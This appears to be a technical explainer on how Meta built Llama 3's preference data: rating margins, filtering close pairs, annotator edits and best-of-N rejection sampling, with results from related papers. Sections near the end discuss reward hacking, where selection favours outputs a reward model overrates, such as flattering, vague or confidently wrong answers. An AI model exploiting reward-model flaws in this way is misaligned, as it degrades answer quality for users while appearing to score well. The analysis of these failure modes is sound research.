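Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose margins and multipliers by hand, with no theory of how people assign ratings. Their alternative matches each rating to a range of score gaps and learns the boundaries between the ranges along with the scores. A gap of 0.5 might turn out to mean "slightly better" and a gap of 2 "much better". They compared this with the margin, the multiplier and a method called soft labels, which converts strength of preference into confidence, treating a strong preference as, say, 95% certain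 and a weak one as 65% certain. The table gives average RewardBench scores, in percent, for three small base models trained on Nvidia's two datasets. The last column is for the version that uses the same boundaries whichever response is preferred.

| Dataset and base model | Margin | Multiplier | Soft labels | Learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
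| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned boundaries won in three of the six rows, and the multiplier beat the margin in five. The ranking varies too much between base models for a developer to safely pick a method from this table. Afsharrad and colleagues also compared learned boundaries with the basic loss, using Llama 3.1 8B and the HelpSteer2 data. The model trained with the basic loss misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, while the one trained with learned boundaries misranked 282, which suggests that the ratings can help a good deal when the dataset is small. Meta had far more comparisons and criticized the margin because its benefit shrank with scale.

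In another test, they shifted ratings by one level in varying shares of the training data, up to all of it. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original ratings. Their method can compensate for such errors by moving its boundaries. Meta's filter has a fixed boundary between "slightly better" and "better", so a one-level error across it would change whether a comparison was used.

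In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that picks alone don't show how much better one response is. Suppose two models differ on two prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one, and the second avoids a spelling mistake on the other. Each model wins once, and annotators might be equally certain of both picks, so a developer couldn't learn from them that the medical error matters more. Whitfill and Slocum use this idea to prove that no training method using only picks can always find the most preferred model.

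Five labellers supplied the missing information by saying how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical. The labellers said this took about 6–10% longer than only picking the better response. In a small test, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 such cases, a version of DPO that used the payment amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

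The gains were more uneven when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full 7-billion-parameter model. The payment-based model favoured the better response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% with ordinary DPO. When they weighted each pair by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment-based model did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Training on preference strength had improved the model on the differences people cared about most, but made it somewhat worse on others. Meta's scale measures importance more crudely, since "significantly better" could describe either a medical correction or a much better poem.

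An annotator's behaviour might indicate how strong a preference is without a rating. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from response times, and it predicted held-out choices better than the basic model did. Its advantage shrank as the link between time and strength became noisier. This could be a serious limitation with real annotators, who also slow down for long answers and interruptions.

### Is it right to discard close pairs?

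Experiments on selecting pairs give the filter some support, though they mostly use a model to measure how close the responses are. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses to each prompt, scored them and built DPO pairs from different parts of the range. Llama 3 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the average and the rejected one two below it. With the same kind of chosen response, the win rate was 34.63% when the rejected one scored only one standard deviation lower than the chosen one. Close pairs were less effective for training in this experiment, but they did not make the model worse than it had been before DPO.

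The low-scoring rejected response may explain part of that result, because the wide and narrow pairs differ in what the model learns to avoid as well as in the size of the gap. The pairs also came from scores, so they lacked the human hesitation that makes Meta's close pairs noisy. *Less is More* (2025) supports selection more broadly, since its method for choosing a subset of pairs produced better assistants than DPO on the full dataset.

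*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps, on the theory that models learn the most from difficult examples. This can be compatible with keeping pairs that people find clear, because the paper's gap measures how far an already trained assistant favours the chosen response, compared with the model it started from. A person may find a pair easy while the assistant has yet to learn the difference, for instance when one of two fluent answers contains an obvious factual error. A developer could therefore follow both rules by keeping pairs that are clear to people and hard for the model.

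The rental contract example shows another weakness in choosing pairs by strength alone, since that pair would easily pass Meta's filter. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that, in a test with Llama 3 8B, models trained on pairs selected for both their gap and the quality of their responses consistently did better than models trained on pairs selected for the gap alone. Meta had other quality checks for its training data, but the preference filter uses only the gap between the responses.

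### The same threshold in Meta's human evaluation

Meta also ignored slight preferences in its human evaluation of Llama 3. Annotators compared answers from two models on a seven-point scale, with three strengths of preference in each direction and "about the same" in the middle. Meta counted a win only when an annotator rated one model's answer "better" or "much better" than the other's.

The evaluation used about 7,000 prompts. They covered single questions in English, Hindi, Spanish, Portuguese, coding and reasoning, and conversations of 2 to 11 turns in English, coding and reasoning. Annotators judged only the final response in each conversation. About 60% of the prompts were hard, 30% medium and 10% easy. Meta kept the prompts from the teams training the models so that nobody could tune Llama 3 to the test.

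In July 2024, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 performed about as well as the January version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It did better in long coding and reasoning conversations and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Its results were mixed against two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 matched GPT-4o in English. It beat Claude in English and matched it in the other languages, but did worse than Claude in coding and reasoning.

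Counting only clear wins makes the result less sensitive to near-random picks, but it can hide a consistent small advantage. Suppose annotators clearly prefer model A on 15 prompts and model B on 15, and slightly prefer A on 50 and B on 20. Meta would count 15 wins for each model, although annotators favoured A almost twice as often. If the training filter did cause Llama 3 to lose some finer distinctions, an evaluation that also ignores slight preferences would be poorly suited to detecting the loss.

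Meta acknowledges that annotators' backgrounds and personal biases can make the results inconsistent or unreliable, because objective criteria for a good answer are hard to define. It also found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced the ratings, and says it was optimizing for those qualities in post-training. An annotator could therefore have rated a response "better" because it was more accurate or because it was more pleasant, and the published win rates do not separate the two.

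## Editing the preferred response

After picking the better response and rating the preference, a Llama 3 annotator could improve the response they had picked, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model how to revise it. This step was evidently optional, since only some prompts had a third response. For those prompts, the edited response ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Meta also collected edits for images and for messages in conversations with tools, under slightly different rules.

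The basil session ended with a request for a one-sentence note to a flatmate. Suppose the annotator chose "Please water the basil when the soil is dry and leave the grow light on." The note omits how long to leave the light on. The annotator can add "for 12 hours a day", or point out the omission and let the model write a new note.

Direct editing produces text that a person partly wrote, while feedback has a model write the text on a person's instructions. Direct editing brings back some of the human writing that the Llama 2 team had stopped buying, but an annotator who starts from a good answer has much less to write. Feedback demands even less of the annotator, who may notice that a proof skips a case without being able to supply the missing step. But the model may misunderstand the feedback or spoil something that was fine.

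Editing is useful because it can produce a response better than either sample, which a comparison can't do. A small edit also isolates what was wrong. When an annotator prefers a response with three basil tips to one with ten, the reason could be the length, the choice of tips or the tone. If an annotator improves a note by changing one phrase, the improvement must come from that phrase.

### Three pairs from one triple

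A triple contains three ordered pairs. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the edited response at 2.0, the chosen one at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.3. The basic reward model loss gives:

| Pair | Score gap | Loss | Size of the loss's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited over chosen | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Edited over rejected | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chosen over rejected | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

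The annotator compared only the chosen and rejected responses. The label "edited over chosen" is based on the assumption that the edit improved the response, and "edited over rejected" follows from that assumption and the annotator's comparison.

If training adds up the three losses, it pushes the edited response's score up with a force of 0.46 and the rejected response's score down with a force of 0.44. The chosen response's score hardly moves, because one pair pushes it up with a force of 0.29 and another pushes it down with a force of 0.31. Without the edit, training would only push it up. The edit therefore trains the reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one but below the edited one.

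*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the loss for triples, so Meta may not have summed the losses for the pairs. Summing them gives 0.88 and makes a triple count about as much as three ordinary comparisons. Averaging them gives 0.29 and makes it count about as much as one. Meta could also have used only neighbouring pairs in the ranking, or a single loss for the whole ranking.

It is also unclear how Meta's filter for close comparisons applies to edits, because Meta mentions no rating of the edited response against the chosen one. A one-phrase edit produces two very similar responses, the kind of pair the filter is meant to remove. But there is a good reason to keep such pairs, because the person who made the edit knows exactly what changed.

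### All the responses in one row

Developers usually give a reward model each response in a separate row, with the prompt repeated every time. Meta put the prompt in a single row, followed by its two or three responses in random order. The average Llama 3 example has about 758 tokens of prompt and earlier conversation before a response of 284. At those lengths, a prompt with three responses takes up about 3,125 tokens in separate rows but only 1,610 in one. Meta found that using a single row made training more efficient with no loss of accuracy, but it gives no figures.

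Meta calls the single row an approximation of the usual method. A language model processes text from left to right, so the score of the last response can depend on the responses before it unless the developer prevents this. Shuffling stops the reward model from learning patterns such as the first response always being the best.

A reward model could also learn a shortcut that shuffling wouldn't remove. The edited and chosen responses often share most of their wording, so the model could learn to give a low score to whichever response in a triple differs most from the other two, since that is usually the rejected one. This wouldn't help it score a response on its own. Meta doesn't say whether it kept responses in the same row from influencing one another's scores, or whether its accuracy tests scored them separately.

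### What a reward model can learn from edits

The reward model is the only place where Meta definitely used edited responses. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, then tested them on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. A small model trained only on which version was the edit picked the better text 67.7% of the time, compared with 40.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without examples. Adding the writers' quality scores for each paragraph before and after editing raised the small model's accuracy to 74.3%. Meta's triples record only the order of the responses, so they lack such scores.

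A reward model might learn to recognize traces of human editing instead of quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested a commercial detector of AI-written text, which helps check for this. On one set of human and AI texts, the detector scored 100% and the reward model trained only on edits scored 99.5%, so the reward model may simply have been detecting human authorship. On the test set built from edited paragraphs, the detector scored 56.5%, close to chance, while the reward model scored 71.2%, so the reward model had evidently learned something that the detector missed.

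The reward model did not generalize to ordinary users' preferences. It scored 46.8% on 1,959 crowdsourced judgements, slightly worse than guessing. Every other model also did poorly, and the best scored just under 60%, so the labels may be noisy. But professional writers also have particular tastes, which a reward model trained on their edits would learn.

### Do edited pairs train a better assistant?

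*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the feedback route. Annotators read pairs of long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, picked the better one, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and gave their reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, producing 277 sequences of revisions with 1,303 steps in all. Marking passages raised the average time per pair only slightly, from 419 seconds for a simple comparison to 455.

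CH-Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model on different pairs from this data. Four people then compared the versions' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Better over worse of two samples | 277 | 1465 |
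| One edit over the original | 277 | 1525 |
| Full rewrite over the original | 277 | 1612 |
| Each step over the one before | 1,303 | 1634 |

The full rewrite is the most like Meta's edited response. Its 147-point lead over ordinary comparisons corresponds to a win rate of about 70%. But the test was small, and the 95% confidence intervals barely separate the stepwise model from the one trained on ordinary comparisons and don't separate it from the other two models trained on edits. The training also differed, because the models trained on edits first went through SFT on the final rewrites, although that step alone did not raise the rating. Plain DPO worked best for the ordinary comparisons, but a different loss worked better for the edited pairs.

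The choice of loss also mattered in an earlier experiment by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama 3 8B's answers to 32,000 prompts and paired each answer with its improved version. They compared these pairs with ones in which GPT-4 Turbo only picked the better of two Llama answers. They trained models with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero, which raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The table shows the change in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 saved models.

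| Training pairs | June, DPO | June, APO-zero | August, DPO | August, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Better of two originals | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |

Revised pairs gave clearly better results only on the June version with APO-zero. With DPO, the method Meta used, they did worse on the June version and about the same on the August one. Keeping the changes small did seem to help, though. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fresh answer instead of revising Llama's, training with DPO lowered the June score by 5 points, even though the better answer again came from the stronger model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues remark that Meta's human revisions for Llama 3.1 seem designed to increase the difference in quality, not to keep the changes small. If so, Meta may have lost some of the benefit of isolating a single fault.

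### Is the edited response really better?

Meta does not describe having a second person check that the edited response was better than the chosen one. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a check is unnecessary because an editor sets out to write something better than the original, which makes the preference reliable "by construction".

This holds up best with skilled editors. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, and expert judges largely preferred the edited versions. But when three of the writers worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about 6. In Meta's triples, a light polish and a thorough rewrite would have the same label.

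In *HelpSteer3*, a companion to Nvidia's preference data, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write feedback on responses and another edit the responses to match it. Bad edits were common at first because the editors ignored the feedback and followed their own ideas. The team also excluded perfect responses, because they can't be improved, and useless ones, because they need rewriting from scratch. Meta's annotators edited whichever response they had picked, which could be perfect or useless.

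At Meta, the annotator who gave the feedback presumably saw the revision, so the main risk was that the model would revise badly. Wang and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a general 70-billion-parameter assistant revised its own answers using feedback from a trained model. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, its score rose only from 85.0% to 85.4%, well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, it rose from 57.6% to 66.2%. A model specially trained to edit reached 87.0% on Arena-Hard. If Llama 3 followed feedback as poorly as the general assistant, its revisions were least reliable on the hard prompts that Meta increasingly wanted.

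CH-Wang and colleagues say they did not check whether each of their revisions was an improvement, and suggest that the intermediate versions may be worse because their style is inconsistent. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) prove that edits can serve as preferences even if some of them make a response worse. They assume, for example, that if an ideal assistant would be three times as likely to write response B as response A, editors are three times as likely to change A into B as B into A. The resulting pairs then fit the Bradley-Terry model, with a response's hidden strength determined by how little editing people would expect to do to it.

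### Length and telltale phrases

If edited responses are usually longer than the originals, a reward model may learn to reward length. This is mainly a risk for code. In the data from Wang and colleagues, editing lengthened the average response by about 10%, but coding answers grew by 35%, from 2,244 to 3,026 characters, probably because editors added comments, explanations and edge cases. General answers grew by 2%, while answers in science and in languages other than English became slightly shorter. The professional writers in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* cut text more than twice as often as they inserted it.

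Training on revised responses can make a model's answers longer. In the experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, DPO lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters when the preferred responses were revised, and by 341 when they were only picked. With APO-zero, the increases were much closer, at 520 and 484. Meta's table of preference data does not separate edited from unedited responses, so it can't show whether Llama 3's edited responses were longer.

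Revisions by a model can also contain phrases that show the response was revised. Wang and colleagues noticed that the general assistant sometimes began its revised answer with "Here's the edited response:" or listed several alternative versions. If such a phrase stays in the data, it appears only in winning responses, and the reward model may learn to favour it. A simple filter would catch the phrase, but Meta doesn't mention one for edits.

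### Learning from text the model did not write

A human-edited response is partly off-policy because it contains words the model might not have chosen. The unedited text becomes outdated as the model improves, because an older model wrote it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case at Amazon, using human corrections of older systems' translations to train a newer model that already translated better overall. On English-to-Hindi text, DPO made no real difference to the share of passages that passed every quality check (−0.4 points), while SFT on the corrections raised it by 1.8 points.

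A loss designed for old edits lowers the probability of both the old translation and its correction, while protecting the new model's own translations and limiting changes at each token. The new model learns what the editors were correcting without imitating their text. This loss added 14.9 points, and professional translators measured a gain of 13.8. The gain came mostly from style and fluency, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points. Old edits were a milder problem for Meta because its DPO data came mainly from recent models.

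Even fresh edits can cause problems if the editor fixes only some of the faults. Misra and colleagues simulated this with a language model as the editor. A thorough editor corrected everything that went against a hidden set of preferences, and a partial editor corrected only some of it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the edits and measured how much the thorough editor still had to change, relative to the length of the answer, so lower numbers are better.

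| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edit over original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT on partial edits barely improved the summaries, because it also taught the model the faults the editor left in. DPO uses an edit only to show which version is better, so incomplete edits hurt it less. But DPO on the thorough editor's edits made the summaries worse than they were without training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, also tended to repeat text until they reached their length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before scoring.

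Much of the difficulty comes from how similar the two texts are. Berger and colleagues found that SFT on corrected translations also made the uncorrected ones more likely, while preference training alone made both less likely. SFT followed by preference training worked best. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes the same fall in both probabilities when DPO is used to separate responses with similar meanings, and the model may end up favouring a third response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that the number of changes is in general a poor predictor of this problem, and that similarity in the model's internal representations is a better one. Meta added a term to its DPO loss to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

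### What Meta left out about its edits

Meta says that "a portion" of its preference data had three ranked responses. It does not say how large that portion was, how it varied by subject or round, or how often annotators edited the text themselves instead of giving feedback. Edits would have had little effect on Llama 3 if they covered 2% of prompts, but they may have shaped much of what the reward model learned about the best answers if they covered 40%.

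Meta also doesn't say whether it used the edited responses for anything besides the reward model. It describes DPO only in terms of chosen and rejected responses, but "chosen" could include an edited version. The small amount of human-curated SFT data may also have included edits. A reward model only has to rank an edited response above the others, so it matters little whether Llama 3 would have written the text itself. SFT and DPO change what the assistant writes, so unfixed faults and unfamiliar wording in the edits could do more harm there.

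## Using the labels to select training examples by rejection sampling

A preference comparison does not necessarily supply a good answer to copy. For SFT, Meta therefore generated new responses to the annotators' prompts and used the reward model to choose among them. Each of the six rounds went roughly as follows:

1. Meta trained a reward model, starting from the pre-trained model, on all the comparisons gathered so far in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better".
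2. It took the prompts that annotators had written.
3. For each prompt, it sampled K responses, typically 10 to 30, from the best recent model. This was usually the best one from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill.
4. It scored the responses with the reward model and kept the one with the highest score.
5. It added the winners to the SFT data, alongside synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated material.
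6. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on this mixture, training it to predict the response but not the prompt.

In statistics, rejection sampling means accepting or rejecting random draws so that the accepted ones follow a chosen distribution. Meta's version keeps only the highest-scoring response, a method researchers usually call best-of-N sampling.

Annotators write the prompts, which determine which tasks the assistant trains on, and their preference labels train the reward model that selects among the sampled responses. But no person has to read the selected response before the assistant trains on it, and models write most of the SFT targets.

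In early coding experiments, Meta found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Selection can make a model's output useful for training because it adds an estimate of which answers people would prefer.

### An example with six samples

Suppose the latest model writes six responses to the annotator with the basil plant and the north-facing window, and an expert gardener later marks them out of 10. The numbers are invented.

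| Sample | Advice | Reward score | Gardener's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use a sunny windowsill | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | Buy a grow light | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | Grow mint instead | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Keep a grow light close to the plant for 12 hours a day | 1.9 | 9 |
| 5 | Buy a grow light, followed by the earlier tips again | 0.9 | 5 |
| 6 | A long, tidy guide that recommends extra water to make up for the dark | 2.3 | 3 |

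If Meta had stopped after four samples, it would have kept the fourth, which is better than either answer the annotator compared. With all six, it keeps the sixth, which trains the assistant to recommend overwatering basil.

### What more samples buy

The highest of K scores rises with K, but more and more slowly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the highest-scoring sample beats a single fresh sample at most K/(K+1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. That limit is 91% for 10 samples and 97% for 30, so generating three times as many samples raises it by about six points.

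Extra samples also don't help if they are all alike. The Llama 2 team found that its chat model needed a fairly high temperature, between 1.2 and 1.3, to get the highest top score from 10 to 100 samples. For Llama 3's answers in languages other than English, Meta at first chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1. High temperatures made the answers more creative but also made the model switch languages unnaturally, so Meta used 0.6 in the final round. It also checked that each response was in the right language and script before the reward model scored it.

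In later rounds, Meta added system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) to steer the samples towards a suitable tone or format. For code, these prompts produced more helpful comments and clearer variable names. The reward model can only select from the sampled responses, so better samples improve the training examples even if the scoring stays the same.

### How far selection shifts the output

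Selection makes some responses more common and others rarer than if the model answered once. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one.

To calculate it, give every possible response a rank $u$, the share of the model's output that scores no higher. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of K samples has rank $u$ with density $Ku^{K-1}$, which is close to K at the top and almost zero at the bottom. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

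$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \log\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\,du = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 1.40 nats for 10 samples and 2.43 for 30. Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound, though earlier papers treated it as exact. If a model can give only two responses, each equally likely, selection can at most double the probability of one, so the shift cannot exceed 0.69 nats however many samples the developer draws. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice, as with a paragraph of advice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different route.

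The bound ensures that no response becomes more than K times as likely as before. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the size of the shift alone does not determine how much harm it does. A small shift can go mostly towards responses the reward model overrates, while a larger one may go mostly towards better answers. The bound also covers only one round of selection, and each new round for Llama 3 sampled from a newer model, so the shifts could accumulate over six rounds.

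### When the highest score is a mistake

Every reward model overrates some responses, and the response with the highest score is likely to be one of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Over-optimization, or reward hacking, means training or selecting so strongly on the reward model's scores that real quality falls.

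If a reward model wildly overrates one response in a thousand, the chance of drawing at least one such response is 1% in 10 samples, 3% in 30 and 40% in 512. This is the main argument for keeping the number of samples per prompt (K) modest, as Meta did.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of rejection sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, and increasingly on the top of the ranking as the number of samples grows. The selected response comes from the top 1% of the model's output about 10% of the time with 10 samples, 26% with 30, and close to half with 64. A reward model that does well on ordinary comparisons can therefore still choose badly if it misranks the top responses.

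Whether drawing more samples eventually does harm depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes. Gui and colleagues prove that more samples never lower the expected quality of the selected response if the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality. If enormous errors are common enough, the selected response eventually becomes no better than a random sample. It can become worse than random if the reward model is least reliable on bad responses.

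In experiments, using a reward model to choose answers has both raised and lowered accuracy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama 3.2 model answer grade-school mathematics problems and used a public reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a harder set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model ranked one wrong response first out of 1,000. That response explained its reasoning at length but calculated half of the wrong person's laundry.

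Yu and colleagues largely prevented the decline by subtracting a penalty for unusual responses from the reward model's score. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that the score was unreliable. With this penalty, accuracy on the grade-school problems was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On the harder reasoning set, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's score, so the score evidently made selection worse there.

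The quality of the reward model seems to matter more than the number of samples. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per problem from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, far more than Meta did, and used four reward models to select among them (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample.

| Reward model | Parameters | Grade-school maths | Maths and chemistry exams | Advanced maths |
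|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Yu and colleagues used the weakest of these reward models for their main results. The others still helped with more than 270 times as many samples as Meta's upper limit of 30, though accuracy may have been higher with fewer samples.

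Of the studies here, Gui and colleagues' used the number of samples closest to Meta's K. They used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering many reward models and five kinds of task with checkable results. More samples rarely made the result worse, and did so only in code generation. This suggests that 10 to 30 samples is fairly safe with a decent reward model. But most of Meta's comparisons concerned ordinary conversation, where there is no correct answer against which to check the chosen response.

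A developer can get some warning from standard tests. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and their performance in best-of-N selection. The correlation was weaker for tests of precise instruction following, which Meta counts as part of its general English data.

In conversation, a reward model's errors are likely to concern style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to ordinary chat questions and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The models differed most from people on vague answers and jargon, both of which the models favoured too often. They also differed on length and flattery, but much less on structure, such as the use of lists.

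Choosing an overrated answer has longer-lasting effects in training than in a live chatbot, where it misleads one user. If the reward model selects such an answer for the SFT data, the next model may learn to produce more like it, and the reward model will then select from those.

### Repairing the reward model between rounds

The next round of annotation can break this cycle. If the new assistant has learned to write long, tidy and wrong answers, annotators will see them and can prefer other answers. The next reward model then trains on those judgements, together with all the earlier ones.

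*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Part of the advantage came from having more data. When the amount of data was the same, a mixture of rounds was only slightly better than the latest round alone.

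In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, over-optimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after the third round. Restarting each round from the original SFT model was the most reliable choice, while a model that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier over-optimization. Meta also restarted each round, from the pre-trained model, but its SFT data included answers written by the previous assistant, which could bring bad habits back. Wolf and colleagues used PPO instead of rejection sampling, so their results are only a rough guide to Llama 3.

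For Llama 2, Meta checked for over-optimization with a second, more general reward model trained on varied public data. If the main reward model's scores had risen while the second's fell, the assistant would probably have been exploiting flaws in the main one. The team saw no such divergence and suspected that its repeated updates helped prevent it. The check would have missed any errors that both reward models shared.

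### How Llama 2 forgot how to rhyme

Selecting samples only from the newest model can also cause the next model to lose some abilities. The Llama 2 team trained each of its first three versions only on samples from the version before. Version 3 improved overall but was worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems.

One plausible explanation is that rejection sampling can pass on only the abilities that the sampled model still shows. If version 2 rarely rhymed well, even its best samples would contain few good rhymes for version 3 to learn from. The problem would be worse if the reward model gave little weight to rhyme.

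The team responded by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. It reports that this brought considerable improvements and fixed the forgetting, which it had noticed by reading outputs, but it gives no figures. Old responses can therefore be useful for SFT even when newer models write better ones on average. For Llama 3, Meta describes sampling from the latest models but does not say whether it also kept the best samples from earlier rounds.

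Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained the smaller models on the answers it selected. The smaller models therefore learned from answers they might never have generated, and the KL bound does not limit how far this training moves them.

### What went into the SFT data

Rejection-sampled answers were one source among several, and the balance of subjects differed sharply from that of the comparisons:

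| Subject | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Code | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.14% |
| Long documents | – | 0.11% |

Reasoning and tools made up 3.6 times as large a share of the SFT data as of the comparisons, and code about twice as large. This suggests that Meta concentrated human labels on everyday English, where it could rarely check answers automatically. Meta did not use rejection sampling for tools.

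Languages other than English also had a larger share of the comparisons than of the SFT data. Meta published the sources of its SFT examples only for these languages. Rejection sampling supplied 18.8% of the examples, human annotators 2.4%, translated reasoning problems 34.6%, and existing language datasets that Meta had rewritten as conversations 44.2%. If other subjects had a similar balance, the reward model chose only a minority of the SFT targets, though it probably chose a larger share for general English.

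Meta doesn't give a total for the SFT data either, but it says it used more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. If the code row includes all of them, the whole mix held at least 18 million examples, which would be consistent with the "over 25M" synthetic examples in the July model card. This is only a rough estimate, because Meta also removed weak examples and repeated some of the best sources several times.

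### Grading the examples again

The best of 30 responses can still be poor, so Meta also graded its SFT data in two other ways. It counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter. Separately, it asked a Llama 3 model to rate general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and presentation, and coding examples on a two-point scale for bugs and for meeting the user's intention. Only examples that the model gave a perfect rating counted as high quality by this second measure.

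The reward model and the Llama rater often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either one marked it as high quality. Meta reported that combining them gave the best recall on an internal test set, meaning it found the largest share of the good examples. This was almost bound to happen, because keeping everything that either method accepts can't lower recall. But it may also let in more bad examples. Suppose 400 of 1,000 examples are good. The reward model marks 250, of which 180 are good, and the Llama rater marks 300, of which 210 are good. If they agree on 120, including 100 good ones, the combined filter keeps 430 examples, of which 290 are good. Recall rises to 73%, from 45% and 53% for the separate methods, but the share of bad examples among those kept also rises, to 33% from 28% and 30%. Meta did not publish the share of bad examples in the data it kept.

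The rule also offers little protection against over-optimization. A response that won because the reward model overrated it will probably score in the top quarter too, and the rule then keeps it even if the Llama rater scores it low. Requiring both methods to agree would have caught more of these cases but discarded many good examples. The two methods might still have shared some errors, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that language models used as judges also differ from people, especially over length and vagueness.

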